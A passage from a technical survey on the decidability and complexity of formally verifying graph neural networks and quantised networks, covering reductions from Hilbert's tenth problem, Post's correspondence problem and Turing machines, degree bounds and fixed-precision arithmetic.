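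Any other system can be encoded in the same way. Each variable gets a colour, each addition becomes a linear condition like condition 1, and each product becomes a pair of conditions like 2 and 3. The resulting GNN is satisfiable if and only if the system has a solution, so satisfiability is undecidable. The construction also works on undirected graphs if "points to" is replaced with "is a neighbour of".

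Even a short equation can make the smallest accepted graph enormous. The smallest solution of x² = 61y² + 1 with y ≥ 1 is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980, so the graph needs more than 3 × 10¹⁸ nodes of the colour for x² alone.

Limiting the size of the network does not make the problem decidable. The GNN above always has three rounds and uses only −1, 0 and 1 as weights. Matiyasevich's theorem also provides a single equation with a parameter k such that no algorithm can decide, given k, whether the equation has a solution. Encoding this equation gives a GNN in which only one bias, the value of k, changes between instances, so the number of rounds, the number of colours and the length of the vectors are all constant. This stronger result follows from the construction given here and is not part of the published theorem.

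### Global readout without incoming edges

Condition 3 is the only one that uses incoming edges, and a GNN with plain ReLU doesn't need it. For the same equation, we require every blue node to point to exactly R green nodes and all other nodes to point to no green nodes. Each node counts its green neighbours, and the readout sums these counts to get B · R, which the GNN compares with R + B + 1. The green nodes no longer represent z, so several blue nodes may point to the same ones. For the solution (2, 3), two red, three blue and two green nodes are enough. Benedikt and colleagues use this idea to prove that satisfiability is undecidable for outgoing-only GNNs with plain ReLU and readout, even with only 15 rounds.

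With truncated ReLU, a node cannot pass on a number greater than 1, so this replacement fails. Benedikt and colleagues left the outgoing-only case with truncated ReLU and readout open. Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues (2025) settled it for integer weights in *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable*. They added counts over the whole graph to the logic K# and proved that satisfiability is NEXPTIME-complete in this case. Readout therefore makes the problem harder than PSPACE, unless PSPACE equals NEXPTIME, but the problem is still decidable.

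One can see directly why the problem is in NEXPTIME. With integer weights and truncated ReLU, every entry of every vector is 0 or 1, so there are at most exponentially many histories. For each history H, let n(H) be the unknown number of nodes that have it. For each history that occurs, we also need numbers k(H, K), which say how many nodes with history K a node with history H points to. The following conditions are necessary and sufficient:

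- k(H, K) is at most n(K), because a node cannot point to more nodes than there are;
- in every round, the node's own vector, its neighbour sum and the readout together produce the next vector in H.

The neighbour sum is linear in the numbers k(H, K), and the readout is linear in the numbers n(H), so all the conditions are linear. Nothing else restricts the graph, because each node's outgoing edges can be chosen freely without affecting the nodes they point to. Deciding whether a system of linear conditions has a whole-number solution is in NP. This system is exponentially large, so the satisfiability problem is in NEXPTIME.

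If the GNN also reads incoming edges, the choices are no longer independent. The edges from nodes with history H to nodes with history K must give the same number when counted at either end. If nodes with the same history have the same numbers of neighbours, this means

n(H) · k(H, K) = n(K) · k′(K, H)

where k′(K, H) is the number of nodes with history H that point to a node with history K. These equations multiply unknowns, which is what the reduction from Hilbert's tenth problem exploits.

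The membership argument also works with rational weights. Every value still has polynomially many bits, and Benedikt and colleagues note that this remains true with global readout. The number of histories is still at most exponential, and the conditions are still linear. The case they list as open is therefore also in NEXPTIME, and because it includes integer weights, it is NEXPTIME-complete. This extension is derived here, not taken from a published theorem.

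### Two further decidable cases

Another way to keep satisfiability decidable on undirected graphs, with both truncated ReLU and a readout, is to avoid using local aggregation and readout in the same round. *Degree-Bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation Is NEXPTIME-Hard* (Sälzer, 2026) reports this result, which is from a 2026 paper by Benedikt, Lu, Perry and Tan.

The three-round GNN above violates this restriction in its first round, where it computes g(v) − B, a number of neighbours minus a total over the whole graph, before truncating. If sums over neighbours and sums over the whole graph must be in separate rounds, a readout round can still test condition 1, which contains only totals. But it has to truncate B to a value between 0 and 1 before any node can compare it with g(v), so the GNN can no longer test condition 2 this way.

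The other case allows plain ReLU but requires the GNN to be monotonic, meaning that adding edges or colours to a graph never lowers a node's output. Nonnegative weights guarantee this, even if some biases are negative. Sälzer reports that Tena Cucala and colleagues showed how to translate monotonic GNNs with sum or maximum aggregation into a form of Datalog, a language of if-then rules for databases, which makes satisfiability decidable. For example, one rule could be that the GNN accepts v if v points to two different red nodes.

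A simple direct argument also works for sum aggregation with nonnegative weights. Every graph with n nodes is part of the complete graph with n nodes, in which every node has every colour and points to every node, including itself. By monotonicity, if a GNN accepts a node of some graph with n nodes, it also accepts the nodes of this complete graph, so an algorithm only has to consider complete graphs. In such a graph all nodes have the same vector, and for large n each entry is a polynomial in n. For example, a round that adds 2 for every red neighbour and subtracts 100 gives ReLU(2n − 100), which is 0 up to n = 50 and 2n − 100 afterwards. The algorithm can then work out whether the first entry ever reaches 1/2.

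The constructions from Hilbert's tenth problem are not monotonic, because they have to test whether two numbers are equal. For example, adding a green node to a graph that satisfies G = R + B + 1 makes the GNN reject it.

### Graphs in which every node is accepted

It is decidable whether a GNN with truncated ReLU and no readout accepts every node of some graph. Benedikt and colleagues prove that the same question is undecidable for GNNs with plain ReLU and no readout that use both edge directions. Their proof simulates a program instead of solving equations.

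The program runs on a two-counter machine, which stores two natural numbers. One type of instruction adds 1 to a counter. Another jumps to a different instruction if a counter is 0, and otherwise subtracts 1 from that counter. A third stops the machine. Marvin Minsky proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such program, whether it ever stops.

The graph contains one node for each step of the run, with an edge to the node for the next step. The node's colour gives the current instruction. Each of the two counters has its own colour, and its value is the number of the node's neighbours in that colour. To check that a counter has increased by 1, the network compares this number with the number of two-step walks through the next step's node to nodes of the counter's colour. Plain ReLU can count these walks. The network must accept at every node, so every step must be correct.

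Each step's node also checks that exactly one earlier node leads to it. Without this check, the sequence of steps could loop back on itself, and a finite graph could represent a run that never ends. The check needs incoming edges. Benedikt and colleagues leave the question open for outgoing-only GNNs with plain ReLU and no readout.

### Results by activation, direction and readout

The table is for coloured graphs, exact arithmetic and sum aggregation. The results for both directions also hold on undirected graphs.

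| Activation | Readout | Edges read | Some node accepted (satisfiability) | Every node accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| truncated ReLU | no | outgoing | PSPACE-complete | decidable |
| truncated ReLU | no | both | PSPACE-complete | decidable |
| truncated ReLU | yes | outgoing | NEXPTIME-complete for integer weights; published as open for rational weights | published as open |
| truncated ReLU | yes | both | undecidable | undecidable |
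| plain ReLU | no | outgoing | NEXPTIME-complete | open |
| plain ReLU | no | both | undecidable | undecidable |
| plain ReLU | yes | outgoing | undecidable | undecidable |
| plain ReLU | yes | both | undecidable | undecidable |

The argument with the numbers n(H) and k(H, K) covers both entries marked "published as open". Allowing only histories whose last vector has a first entry of at least 1/2 ensures that the GNN accepts every node and keeps the conditions linear.

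Benedikt and colleagues add that their satisfiability results also apply to deciding whether two GNNs accept the same nodes in all graphs. In the undecidable cases, therefore, no program can determine for every pair of GNNs whether the smaller one can replace the larger one without changing any decision.

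## Numerical node labels and limits on the graph

In the previous sections, graph nodes had colours from a finite list. In many applications, their labels contain numbers instead. For example, a node's label in a graph of computing tasks might include the task's expected duration. If labels can be arbitrary vectors of rational numbers, the satisfiability problem includes feedforward satisfiability even when the graph has only one node, because that node's label can serve as the network's input.

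Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, study such labels on undirected graphs. In their definition, each round applies a feedforward ReLU network to the node's own vector and the sum of its neighbours' vectors. In the terms used so far, this is one round that reads the neighbours, followed by several that do not. They distinguish two kinds of GNN:

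- A node classifier gives a result for one marked node.
- A graph classifier adds up the final vectors of all nodes and applies one more network to the sum, so it has a global readout, but only at the end.

For graph classifiers, they prove that no algorithm can decide whether some graph makes the classifier output 0. For node classifiers, they prove that satisfiability is decidable if the specification limits the graph's degree, the largest number of neighbours any node has.

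### Post's correspondence problem as a graph

The undecidability proof starts from a problem about words that Emil Post published in 1946. Given a finite list of pairs of words, the problem is to decide whether we can choose a sequence of pairs, with repetitions allowed, so that the first words joined together spell the same text as the second words. No algorithm can do this for every list, even if the words use only two letters.

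Sälzer and Lange give the example

1. (aab, aa)
2. (b, abb)
3. (ba, bb)

The sequence 1, 3, 1, 2 is a solution, because both sides spell aabbaaabb. The words start at different places on the two sides.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | a | a | b | b | a | a | a | b | b |
| First word starts | pair 1 | | | pair 3 | | pair 1 | | | pair 2 |
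| Second word starts | pair 1 | | pair 3 | | pair 1 | | pair 2 | | |

A solution becomes a graph with three chains of nodes. The first chain has a node for each letter on the first side, and the second chain has one for each letter on the second side. An edge joins the nodes at the same position in these two chains. The third chain has a node for each use of a pair, with edges to the letters where the pair's two words start. In the example, the third node of this chain represents the second use of pair 1 and has edges to letter 6 of the first chain and letter 5 of the second.

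No node needs more than four neighbours. A letter has up to two neighbours in its chain, one partner in the other letter chain and at most one pair node. A pair node has up to two neighbours in its chain and one in each of the other two chains.

Most checks compare a node with its neighbours. Partners must have the same letter, for example, and each pair node must lead to two words from the same pair. The numbers in the labels keep the chains in order. Every letter node stores its position, starting from 1 and 2. The position of each later node inside the chain must be the average of those of its two chain neighbours. Partners must have equal positions, and the positions that a pair node leads to must increase along the third chain.

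A separate ring of nodes that all store the same number would also meet the averaging condition. The sum over the whole graph excludes such rings. It checks that each chain has exactly one start and one end, and that the number of nodes in the chain equals the position stored at its end.

Sälzer and Lange call a system of such conditions a graph linear program, because each condition combines linear inequalities about a node's label and the sum of its neighbours' labels. A GNN can test the conditions in one message-passing round by computing an error for each condition, which is 0 if the condition holds and positive otherwise. To test "A and B", it adds the two errors. To test "A or B", it computes

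ReLU(f₂ − k · ReLU(1 − f₁))

where f₁ and f₂ are the errors of A and B. This works if f₁ is either 0 or at least 1 and f₂ is never larger than k. If f₁ = 0, the result is 0, and if f₁ ≥ 1, it is f₂. The conditions in the proof are chosen so that one side of every "or" concerns only colours and other whole numbers, which makes f₁ suitable.

The final readout adds up the errors of all nodes, so the output is 0 if and only if the graph encodes a solution. With a small change, the same proof shows that robustness of graph classifiers is undecidable. The earlier proofs based on Hilbert's tenth problem needed nodes with arbitrarily many neighbours, but here degree 4 is enough. Limiting the degree therefore does not make satisfiability decidable for GNNs that sum over the whole graph.

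### Multiplication with stored numbers

Node classifiers have no such sum. On coloured graphs, satisfiability for truncated ReLU GNNs without readout is PSPACE-complete, but with numerical labels and unlimited degree it is undecidable. Sälzer and Lange point out that undecidability can arise if the specification can require a node with edges to all others, because that node's neighbour sum is then in effect a global readout and their reduction works again.

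The problem is undecidable even without such a specification. The following argument is not a published theorem, but it needs only a small change to the earlier multiplication proofs. Take a root with x red neighbours and y blue ones. The root's label contains the numbers x, y and z, and each blue neighbour stores a copy of x. In the first round, the GNN tests whether

- the root has x red and y blue neighbours;
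- each blue neighbour has exactly one root among its own neighbours and has copied x correctly;
- the copies add up to z.

The last condition holds only if z = x · y. Further rounds collect the errors at the root. Each product in a system of equations gets its own entry for copies, and additions are linear conditions on the root's label. The GNN is then satisfiable if and only if the system has a solution in the natural numbers.

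On coloured graphs, truncated ReLU prevents this because the root cannot send a large number to its neighbours. With numerical labels, the neighbours' labels already contain the number, so the root does not need to send it. The GNN takes the labels as input before any truncation and only needs to compute whether two numbers differ.

### Why a bound on the degree helps

The root in this construction has x + y neighbours, so a limit on the degree also limits the numbers the construction can multiply. More generally, a degree limit leaves only finitely many graphs to consider, apart from differences in their labels.

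After L rounds, a node's vector depends only on the tree of walks of length at most L that start there. If no node has more than d neighbours, this tree has at most

1 + d + d(d − 1) + … + d(d − 1)^(L−1)

nodes. For d = 3 and three rounds, the bound is 1 + 3 + 6 + 12 = 22. There are finitely many trees of this size if we ignore the labels. The algorithm by Sälzer and Lange goes through them one by one. For each tree, it writes out the GNN's computation as one feedforward network whose inputs are the labels of all the tree's nodes. An algorithm for feedforward satisfiability then decides whether suitable labels exist.

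For d = 3, the bound equals 3 · 2^L − 2, so the feedforward network can be exponentially larger than the GNN. A nondeterministic machine can guess the tree and the activation pattern and solve the resulting linear program in exponential time, which puts the problem in NEXPTIME. For a degree bound written in unary, Sälzer cites this upper bound from his 2025 thesis, *The Complexity of Formal Verification of Neural Network Based Models*. The same count covers a degree bound written in binary, because if d has n bits, the tree has fewer than 2^(nL+1) nodes, which is still exponential.

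Researchers already knew that degree-bounded satisfiability with numerical labels was PSPACE-hard. In November 2026, Sälzer proved that it is NEXPTIME-hard even for d = 3 and truncated ReLU, using a proof idea proposed by OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. The problem is therefore NEXPTIME-complete.

The problem is not NEXPTIME-hard for any smaller degree bound. If every node has at most two neighbours, the tree is a path with at most 2L + 1 nodes. The feedforward network then has polynomial size, so the problem is in NP, which is provably smaller than NEXPTIME.

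### A machine configuration in three numbers

For every problem in NEXPTIME, some nondeterministic Turing machine solves it in at most 2^h steps, where h is polynomial in the length of the input w. Sälzer constructs a GNN that accepts a node of some graph of degree at most 3 if and only if the machine has an accepting run on w. The graph encodes this run.

Three numbers between 0 and 1 can store a configuration of the machine, meaning its state, head position and tape at one moment. Two represent the tape to the left and right of the head, with the symbol nearest the head as the leading digit, much as in the repeated blocks of width 4. The third represents the state and the symbol under the head.

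If the tape has two symbols, 1 for blank and 2 for a mark, the construction uses base 4. An empty side of the tape is 0.111… = 1/3, and a side with one mark next to the head is 0.2111… = 7/12. Every side of a tape gives a number between 1/3 and 2/3.

Adding a symbol a to the front of a number x gives (x + a)/4, and removing a symbol a from the front of a number x gives 4x − a. Removing the wrong symbol gives a number outside the interval from 1/3 to 2/3. For example, removing a 2 from 7/12 gives 1/3, but removing a 1 gives 4/3. A GNN can therefore check which symbol comes next without extracting it.

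Suppose the rule is "on symbol 1, write 2 and move right", the left side is empty, and the right side has one mark next to the head.

| | Left side | Under the head | Right side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1/3 | 1 | 7/12 |
| After | (1/3 + 2)/4 = 7/12 | 2 | 4 · 7/12 − 2 = 1/3 |

All the conditions for such a step are linear equations and inequalities. There is one case for each combination of a rule and a symbol that can come under the head. Further cases let the machine stay in an accepting configuration, so a shorter run can be extended to exactly 2^h steps. The machine is fixed, so the number of cases does not depend on w.

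A truncated ReLU network can compute an error that is 0 if at least one case applies and positive otherwise. For each case, the network adds up the amounts by which that case's inequalities fail and truncates the sum at 1. It then takes the smallest of these truncated sums, computing the minimum as the narrow ReLU networks did.

### The run as a binary tree

Sälzer represents the run as a tree by repeatedly splitting it in half. Each node stores the first and last configurations of a part of the run, and its two children store those of that part's two halves. A run with eight steps, from c0 to c8, gives a tree of height 3. A path with one node per step would also describe the run, but it would be exponentially long, and a GNN with polynomially many rounds could not pass information from one end to the other.

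```
                            (c0,c8)
               ┌───────────────┴───────────────┐
            (c0,c4)                         (c4,c8)
       ┌───────┴───────┐               ┌───────┴───────┐
    (c0,c2)         (c2,c4)         (c4,c6)         (c6,c8)
   ┌───┴───┐       ┌───┴───┐       ┌───┴───┐       ┌───┴───┐
(c0,c1) (c1,c2) (c2,c3) (c3,c4) (c4,c5) (c5,c6) (c6,c7) (c7,c8)
```

Every node has at most a parent and two children, which is why degree 3 is enough. In the first round, the GNN makes the following checks:

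- At the root, the first configuration is the machine's starting configuration on w, and the last one is accepting.
- At an inner node with the pair (x, y), the left child starts with x, the right child ends with y, and the left child ends where the right child starts.
- At a leaf with the pair (x, y), the machine can get from x to y in one step.

A node in a GNN receives only the sum of its neighbours' labels. To keep the neighbours' values separate in that sum, the encoding gives each label a block of entries for every combination of level and side (left or right). The seven entries in a block are one marker and six numbers, three for each of the two configurations. A node sets the marker in its own block to 1 and all other blocks to 0. For height 3, each label has eight blocks and 56 entries.

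For example, the node (c0,c4) has three neighbours. In the sum of their labels, the pair (c0,c8) is in a block for level 0, (c0,c2) in the block for level 2 left, and (c2,c4) in the block for level 2 right. The markers count the neighbours of each kind, so the GNN can also check that the node has exactly one left and one right child.

After the first round, each node has an error between 0 and 1, which is 0 if its checks succeeded. In each of the next h rounds, every node adds its neighbours' errors to its own and caps the sum at 1. Errors cannot cancel because they are never negative. If the leaf (c5,c6) has an error of 1/10, the error reaches (c4,c6) in the first of these rounds, (c4,c8) in the second and the root in the third.

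The GNN then computes 1 minus the root's errors, truncates the result and accepts only if it is exactly 1. The threshold of 1/2 used in earlier sections would also work if one more round subtracted 1/2.

The labels may contain any rational numbers, including ones that do not represent a tape, and the checks at the leaves do not exclude these directly. However, the root requires c0 to be the genuine starting configuration. If the first configuration at a leaf is genuine, the check forces the second to be genuine too, and the next leaf starts from that one. Every configuration in the run is therefore genuine. The graph also does not have to be a tree, because if two branches share a node, the argument still works when we treat the shared node as two copies.

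For h = 100, the labels have 1,414 entries, and the GNN needs only 101 rounds that use information from neighbouring nodes. The run has 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and the tree has more than 2 × 10³⁰ nodes. The construction also works with plain ReLU, because trunc(z) = ReLU(ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1)).

### The same bound on coloured graphs

For coloured graphs, Sälzer notes that degree-bounded satisfiability is in PSPACE, because an algorithm can still check the tree one branch at a time. The same holds if the labels are rational numbers from a fixed finite set. The problem is also PSPACE-hard for degree 3, because Ladner's tree for quantified Boolean formulas gives each node at most two children.

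The tree in Sälzer's proof also has polynomial height, so each branch has polynomially many nodes. But a machine can write 2^h symbols on its tape in 2^h steps, and a label then needs about 2^h digits. An algorithm with polynomial memory cannot store even one such label. Truncation does not help, because it limits the numbers the GNN computes but not the labels it receives.

### A known graph

In many verification questions, the graph is fixed and only the labels can vary. The GNN then becomes an ordinary feedforward network. Hojny, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* that a message-passing step on a fixed graph is a dense layer.

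The two-round GNN from the introduction to GNNs shows how this works. In its three-node graph, u points to v and w, v points to w, and w points to u. If x_u, x_v and x_w are the unknown labels, the first round computes

u₁ = ReLU(−3x_u + 2x_v + 2x_w)

v₁ = ReLU(−3x_v + 2x_w)

w₁ = ReLU(−3x_w + 2x_u)

The second round computes

u₂ = ReLU(u₁ + v₁ + w₁)

v₂ = ReLU(v₁ + w₁)

w₂ = ReLU(w₁ + u₁)

This is a feedforward network with three inputs, two layers and six ReLU neurons. A missing edge becomes a weight of 0. For example, x_u does not appear in the formula for v₁, because v does not point to u.

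With the labels 0, 1 and 1, the GNN rejects v, since v₂ = 0 is below 1/2. Suppose each label may change by at most ε. The largest possible value of −3x_v + 2x_w is

−3(1 − ε) + 2(1 + ε) = 5ε − 1

and w₁ stays at 0 as long as ε ≤ 3/5. The GNN can therefore accept v only if 5ε − 1 ≥ 1/2, which means ε ≥ 3/10. For smaller changes, its decision is robust.

In general, applying a GNN with L rounds and vectors of length m to a graph with N nodes gives a feedforward network with N · m · L ReLU neurons. Its size is polynomial in the sizes of the graph and the GNN. An activation pattern with one bit per neuron is therefore a short certificate, as for any feedforward network, so satisfiability on a known graph is in NP. It is also NP-hard, because the graph may have only a single node. Checking that no allowed change to the labels alters a decision is therefore coNP-complete.

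Neither the direction of the edges nor a global readout changes this result. On a known graph, the sum over all nodes is one more linear expression with a fixed number of terms.

If the question is about one node and the GNN has L rounds and no readout, nodes more than L steps away do not affect the answer. Hojny and colleagues describe typical test graphs with about 3,000 nodes and 3,000 numbers per node, or about nine million inputs. If each node receives messages from at most three others, the result at one node after two rounds depends on at most 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 nodes, or about 39,000 inputs.

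*Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers* (Wu, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) studies Decima, a GNN that schedules jobs on a computing cluster. Each job is a graph whose nodes are the stages of a computation, and the GNN gives each candidate stage a score. One question is whether users can get their jobs scheduled earlier by misreporting information about them. The graph is known, and linear inequalities describe the numbers that users might report. Such a GNN typically has more than 100 layers when written out as a feedforward network. Decima uses a variant of ReLU that is also piecewise linear, so the problem is in NP despite the depth.

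### A bounded number of nodes

If the edges may also change, the certificate can include them. Chernobrovkin and colleagues consider GNNs that compute with numbers of a fixed bit width and ask whether such a GNN accepts a node of some graph with at most N nodes. They prove this problem NP-complete if N is written in unary. To show membership in NP, a nondeterministic machine guesses the graph with its labels and runs the GNN on it. The hardness proof reduces from propositional satisfiability and uses no edges.

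The same result holds for exact arithmetic and arbitrary rational labels, although the theorem does not cover this case. The certificate consists of the edges and an activation pattern for the resulting feedforward network, and solving a linear program gives the labels. This works even for the graph classifiers whose satisfiability is undecidable without a bound on the number of nodes.

It also covers attacks that add or remove a limited number of edges in a known graph. A graph with 3,000 nodes has about nine million possible directed edges, so there are about 10²⁰ ways to change three of them. A certificate only has to contain the three changed edges and the activation pattern.

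If N is written in binary instead of unary, the graph can be exponentially large. Sälzer's reduction then shows that the problem is NEXPTIME-hard for numerical labels, because his tree has fewer than 2^(h+1) nodes and his checks would also work without the degree bound.

Chernobrovkin and colleagues justify the bound by pointing out that people usually look for small counterexamples. But even if no counterexample has at most N nodes, there may be a larger one. For example, the GNN that accepts only nodes with at least 2¹⁰⁰ red neighbours would pass every such test that a computer could run.

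The table compares the limits for exact arithmetic and sum aggregation on undirected graphs. "Known edges" means that only the labels can vary.

| Limit on the graph | Colours, truncated ReLU, no readout | Rational labels, no readout | Rational labels, plain ReLU, sum over all nodes at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | PSPACE-complete | undecidable | undecidable |
| degree at most 4 | PSPACE-complete | NEXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
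| at most N nodes, N in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| known edges | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

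## Fixed-precision arithmetic

The results so far assume exact arithmetic, in which a number can have as many digits as it needs. Hardware instead stores every number in a fixed number of bits, called the bit width. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2023) describes quantisation as replacing a network's 32-bit or 64-bit floating-point numbers with shorter fixed-point numbers, such as 8-bit ones. This saves memory and computing time. Tesla's self-driving chip, for example, runs 8-bit networks.

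A satisfiability question can have a different answer for a quantised network than for the exact network it came from. Fixed precision usually leaves the complexity unchanged for feedforward networks. It often lowers the complexity for graph neural networks, because nodes can no longer store the arbitrarily large numbers that the undecidability proofs for coloured graphs with plain ReLU require.

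### A four-bit network

*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) defines a fixed-point format by its total number b of bits and its number f of bits after the binary point. The format contains n/2ᶠ for every integer n from −2ᵇ⁻¹ to 2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1. For b = 4 and f = 1, these are the sixteen numbers −4, −3.5, …, 3, 3.5.

If a result falls between two of these numbers, the arithmetic rounds it. If a result lies outside the range, it overflows. Saturating arithmetic then returns the nearest end of the range, so 3 + 3 = 3.5. Wraparound arithmetic continues from the other end, so 3.5 + 0.5 = −4.

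Consider a network with one input x and two ReLU neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(2x), h₂ = ReLU(x), y = h₁ − h₂

In exact arithmetic, y = x for every x ≥ 0. In the four-bit format with saturation, h₁ cannot exceed 3.5.

| x | h₁ exact | h₁ four-bit | y exact | y four-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
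| 2.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.5 | 3 | 0.5 |

Suppose the allowed inputs are 0 ≤ x ≤ 3 and we ask whether y can be 2 or more. The exact network can produce such an output, but the four-bit network never exceeds 1.5. Now suppose the allowed inputs are 2 ≤ x ≤ 3 and we ask whether y can be 1 or less. The exact network's output is always above 1 on these inputs, but the four-bit network outputs 0.5 at x = 3. If outputs of at most 1 are dangerous, a verifier that uses exact arithmetic would prove the network safe on these inputs, even though the deployed four-bit version fails at x = 3.

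Rounding can change answers too. In exact arithmetic, ReLU(x/2) + ReLU(x/2) equals x for x ≥ 0. At x = 0.5, each neuron should output 1/4, which the four-bit format cannot represent. If the arithmetic rounds down, both neurons output 0, so the network outputs 0 instead of 0.5.

Such differences also occur in realistic networks. Jia and Rinard constructed inputs that fooled the floating-point implementation of a network that a verifier had proved robust in exact arithmetic (cited in Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020, *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*).

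### Feedforward networks with few bits

If a network's weights are already in the fixed format, satisfiability is in NP because a satisfying input is itself a short certificate. Each number in the input is no longer than a weight. Without using activation patterns or linear programs, an algorithm can run the network on the input, including all rounding and overflow, and check the result against the specification.

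The problem is also NP-hard, because the reduction from 3-SAT uses only simple weights such as 0, 1/2 and 1. Alsmann and colleagues use enough bits to count up to the number of clauses. With saturation, four bits are enough for any formula, though this argument is not in their paper. The four bits represent the whole numbers from −8 to 7, and the inputs satisfy 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1, so each input is 0 or 1. The clause neurons ReLU(1 − sⱼ) from the original reduction are then enough, where sⱼ counts the true literals in clause j. The network outputs their sum, which may saturate at 7 but stays positive if any clause fails, so the output is 0 exactly for satisfying assignments.

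### PSPACE-hardness with very wide numbers

Henzinger and colleagues prove that satisfiability for quantised feedforward networks is PSPACE-hard. This is compatible with the NP result because their problem differs from the one above in two ways.

The first is the specification, which they write in a bit-vector logic. Its formulas treat numbers as strings of bits, combine them with bitwise "and", "or" and "not", and test whether two strings are equal. For example, (y₁ & y₂) = 0 means that y₁ and y₂ have no 1 in the same position. A list of linear inequalities cannot express this in general.

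The second is that the instance encodes the bit width in binary. A single input can then have exponentially many bits, which makes it too long to serve as a certificate.

The proof reduces from quantified Boolean formulas. If a formula has k universal variables, there are 2ᵏ combinations of their values, and the network uses numbers with 2ᵏ bits, one for each combination. Each variable becomes one such number, which lists the variable's value in every combination. Take the true formula

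∀p ∃q ∀r ((p ↔ q) or r)

with two universal variables and therefore four bits.

| Bit position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| r | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| q | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (p ↔ q) or r | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The specification evaluates the propositional part at all positions at once and requires the result to be 1111. The network input for q is free, but q may depend only on p, because r is quantified after q. The network enforces this by repeating the first two bits of the input. For the false formula ∀p ∃q ∀r (q ↔ r), the specification holds only if q = 0011, but the repetition allows only 0000, 0101, 1010 and 1111.

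The patterns for p and r have 2ᵏ bits, which is too long to write into the instance, so the network has to compute them. It starts from an input of all 1s, which the specification enforces by requiring that the first bit is 1 and that every 1 is followed by another 1. Each neuron can shift its value to the right by a number of places that the instance gives in binary. In the example, shifting 1111 by two places gives 0011, the pattern for r. Shifting 1111 by one place gives 0111, and subtracting 0011 leaves 0100. Adding 0001, which is 0100 shifted by two places, gives 0101, the pattern for p. Each round of copying doubles the number of copies, so about k rounds are enough for longer patterns.

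### What causes the jump from NP

Henzinger and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty to the quantised network, because satisfiability for their bit-vector logic alone is in NP. Alsmann and colleagues disagree and attribute it to the richer specification language. Each explanation leaves something out, because the proof needs the network, the bit-vector specification and the binary width together. Without any one of them, the problem is in NP:

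- If the width is in unary, every input has polynomially many bits and can be the certificate. Alsmann and colleagues prove NP-completeness for networks that are already quantised, even with bit-vector specifications. The width then adds nothing to the length of the instance, because the weights are at least that long.
- If there is no network, the bit positions do not affect one another. A solution needs one position to show that two strings differ, for each pair that must differ, and most of the other positions can be copies.
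- If the specification consists of linear inequalities, Alsmann and colleagues prove NP-completeness even when the width is in binary.

The last result has the weakest support. Its proof assumes that an algorithm can quantise the weights in polynomial time, but rounding 1/3 to 2ᵏ binary places gives a number too long to write down in that time. The proof also bounds the length of the input using exact linear programs, with no discussion of how rounding affects them.

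The network's role is to connect different bit positions. Shifts by one place are enough for PSPACE-hardness, by the following argument, which comes from neither paper. For a machine with m bits of memory, the network has one input per memory bit, and bit t of that input records the memory bit's value after t steps. Halving an input and rounding down moves every bit one place to the right, so the value after step t + 1 lines up with the value after step t in the original input. A bit-vector formula can then check all the machine's steps at once. This argument also works for networks with ordinary rational weights, in which a direct shift by 2ᵏ places would need an exponentially long weight.

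The problem with binary width and bit-vector specifications is also in PSPACE for fixed-point numbers. Alsmann and colleagues describe an automaton that reads all inputs and outputs bit by bit, starting with the lowest bit, as in addition by hand. Its state contains the current position, the carry for every sum, an activation pattern and a guess about rounding. The automaton computes each bit of a weight as needed, so it never stores the whole number. It has exponentially many states, but each state has a short description, so an algorithm can search for an accepted input in polynomial space.

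Floating-point numbers make this harder because adding two of them requires shifting one until their exponents match, and the automaton would have to store one bit for each position shifted. If the number of exponent bits is constant, the problem is still PSPACE-complete. In general, it is PSPACE-hard and in NEXPTIME, but its exact complexity is open.

| Bit width | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
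|---|---|---|
| network already quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| in binary, fixed-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| in binary, floating-point with a constant number of exponent bits | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| in binary, general floating-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

A formula with 100 universal variables would need numbers with more than 10³⁰ bits, which no processor can handle. The first row applies to 8-bit and 32-bit networks.

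### Graph neural networks without readout

For GNNs, a fixed width limits the numbers but not the size of the graph, so the input graph can still be too large to serve as a certificate. In *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*, Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025) study outgoing-only GNNs with local sum aggregation whose node labels are n-bit numbers. They write n in unary because storing such a number takes n bits anyway. The specification consists of linear inequalities on the marked node's label and the GNN's output for that node.

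They translate the GNN and the specification into a logic whose expressions contain

- constants and the entries xᵢ of a node's label;
- sums of expressions and products of a constant and an expression;
- α(ξ), the activation function applied to an expression ξ;
- agg(ξ), the sum of ξ over the node's neighbours.

A basic formula has the form ξ ≥ k, and formulas can be combined with "and", "or" and "not". For example, agg(1) = 4 holds at nodes with exactly four neighbours. As with the logic K#, the translation takes polynomial time.

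To decide whether a formula is satisfiable, Sälzer and colleagues use a tableau method, which builds a graph by guessing values. Their example is a GNN that detects bots in a social network. If x is the number of messages an account sends per minute, the GNN computes

y₁ = ReLU(x/125) and y₂ = agg(x)/1000

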